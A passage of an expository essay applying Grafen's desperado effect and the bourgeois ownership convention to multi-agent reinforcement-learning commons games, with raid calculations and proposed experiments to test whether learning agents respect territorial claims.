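The model doesn't assume that owners fight better or value the prize more. The reverse rule, in which owners yield and intruders fight, would earn the same payoffs. Ownership settles the contest only because both sides expect it to, which makes the rule a convention. People seem to favour the bourgeois rule, however. In a laboratory hawk–dove game, *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) found that possession led people to coordinate only on that rule.

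Learning agents don't reproduce, but the same comparison shows whether an agent would gain by abandoning the rule while the others keep it. In the earlier Rooms example, the prize was slightly smaller than the possible loss, so an agent did better to respect an equally strong neighbour's patch, but there the would-be invader had 20 active squares of its own to lose.

### Intruders with nothing to lose

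Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objected that $V$ and $C$ aren't fixed, but depend on whether the population respects owners. If it does, a territory is worth more, because whoever wins it will keep it for a long time. An animal without one also has less to lose by fighting, because it has little chance of ever breeding if it keeps yielding. Respect for ownership therefore makes itself less stable by raising $V$ and lowering $C$.

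Grafen called this the "desperado effect". It is strongest when territories last, animals can't breed without one, and vacant territories are rare. Any rule that makes some individuals lose permanently has the same problem. A rule that favours older animals avoids this, because a young animal that yields now can expect to benefit later. Short-lived territories avoid it too. For example, the speckled wood butterfly defends patches of sunlight that soon disappear, so a butterfly without a patch can expect to find one later.

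In the commons game, a tagged agent loses only the apples it could have collected during its time-out, and an agent from depleted ground would have collected very few. Suppose a raid on a patch takes 10 steps and yields 5 apples if it succeeds. If it fails, the raider also spends 25 steps in time-out. With $r$ for the number of apples that the agent would otherwise collect per step and $q$ for its chance of success, the raid is worthwhile if

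$$5q > r\,[10 + 25(1-q)].$$

| Apples the agent collects elsewhere | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 1 every 10 steps | 47% |
| 1 every 20 steps | 28% |
| 1 every 100 steps | 7% |
| None | Any chance at all |

(The size of the patch and the length of the raid are invented.) An agent with good ground should usually leave its neighbour alone. An agent on bare ground should raid no matter how likely it is to fail, and in the commons game bare ground stays bare until the episode ends. By keeping others off the best patch, the armed agent helps create rivals with no reason to respect its claim.

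The Territory games punish a failed invasion much more heavily, by removing the agent for the rest of the episode and cancelling all its claims. But this also doesn't deter an agent that has no claims and no hope of making any. Rooms avoids this problem at the start by giving every agent a room, but in Inside Out some agents may end up with very little wall.

### Does a corridor solve the problem?

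A defender with a single corridor to watch might win almost every encounter, which could make raids pointless. Grafen considered the equivalent argument about animals, that intruders yield because owners are better fighters. He replied that a non-owner with no other prospects will fight even if its chance of winning is small, so owners have to fight to keep their territories and can't rely on a display of strength.

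The same calculation shows how much a corridor could help. If a raid succeeds only 1% of the time, an agent should stay out even if its alternative is as poor as about one apple every 700 steps. An agent with no alternative should still keep trying, and at 35 steps per failed raid it could make about 28 attempts in an episode. Eleven such agents would make about 308 attempts, roughly one every three steps, with about a 95% chance that at least one would succeed.

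Even so, the defender could still benefit from conserving its apples. One successful raid about every 325 steps is a rate of roughly 0.3% per step, far below the 4% at which restraint stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. By that calculation, leaving the last apple would still be worth about 3.8 apples. The corridor can therefore protect the resource even though nobody respects the defender's claim, but only if the defender guards it constantly.

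In practice, learning agents may give up long before making 300 attempts, as the agents that trained among twelve tagging bots in Melting Pot's closed rooms probably did. Such agents might leave a defender alone, but only because they never learned what they could gain.

### What would count as respect?

An agent that stays off a patch may be afraid of the defender, unaware of the apples, busy elsewhere or waiting for a better chance. Grafen points out that an animal looking for a territory has to approach several owners to find a vacancy or a weak opponent, and leaves most of them without a serious fight. An observer would record a long series of victories for owners, even though the intruder would fight as soon as it found a weak opponent. Kokko, Lopez-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) found the evidence from animals inconclusive because experiments often can't separate an animal's motivation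 to fight from the outcome of the contest.

Researchers have more control over artificial agents, so they could give all the agents the same beam, let them remember earlier events and recognise one another, and put them on a map they hadn't seen before. They could then randomise which of two agents reached a patch first. If the agents respect ownership, the same agent should defend the patch when it arrives first and keep off when it arrives second, even when the other agent is facing away and would be easy to tag. An agent that had only learned to avoid a dangerous corner would not be expected to behave this way on a new map.

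This still wouldn't distinguish respect for an owner from caution around any rival standing among apples. To test this, researchers could move the first agent away for a while and let the second take the patch. If the agents respect earlier claims, the second should give way when the first returns. If the first gave way instead, the agents would be deferring to whichever one was there at the time. Stronger evidence of ownership would be a third agent that left the patch alone while it was unoccupied, or tagged an intruder when it had nothing to gain by doing so.

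Disabling the first agent's beam would also be informative, but only in occasional test episodes with learning switched off. Under the bourgeois rule, intruders yield because owners would fight, so if owners could never fight, even a real convention should fade.

None of the studies of the commons game or Territory described above reports a test like these. The winning team in the Melting Pot Contest respected its teammates' claims, but only because its programmers had written that rule. Two studies of learning agents deal with related behaviour. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) found that adding pointless rules helped agents learn to enforce and comply with rules. This suggests that agents might also learn to enforce ownership, although a rule against entering someone's patch depends on who got there first.

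*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that came to exchange resources and tolerate theft. Exchange would bring agents closer to a right of alienation, at least over goods they carry. Tolerated theft is evidence against property, since the holder gives way to the taker, often because defending the goods would leave the holder worse off than losing them.

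*Who Owns That?* (2026) evaluates language models' intuitions about ownership. A model could correctly judge that a patch belongs to another player and still harvest all of it when its own patch was depleted. Guo and colleagues' harvesting game would be a good way to test for this, because its players keep written notes between trials and could record who had claimed which patch.
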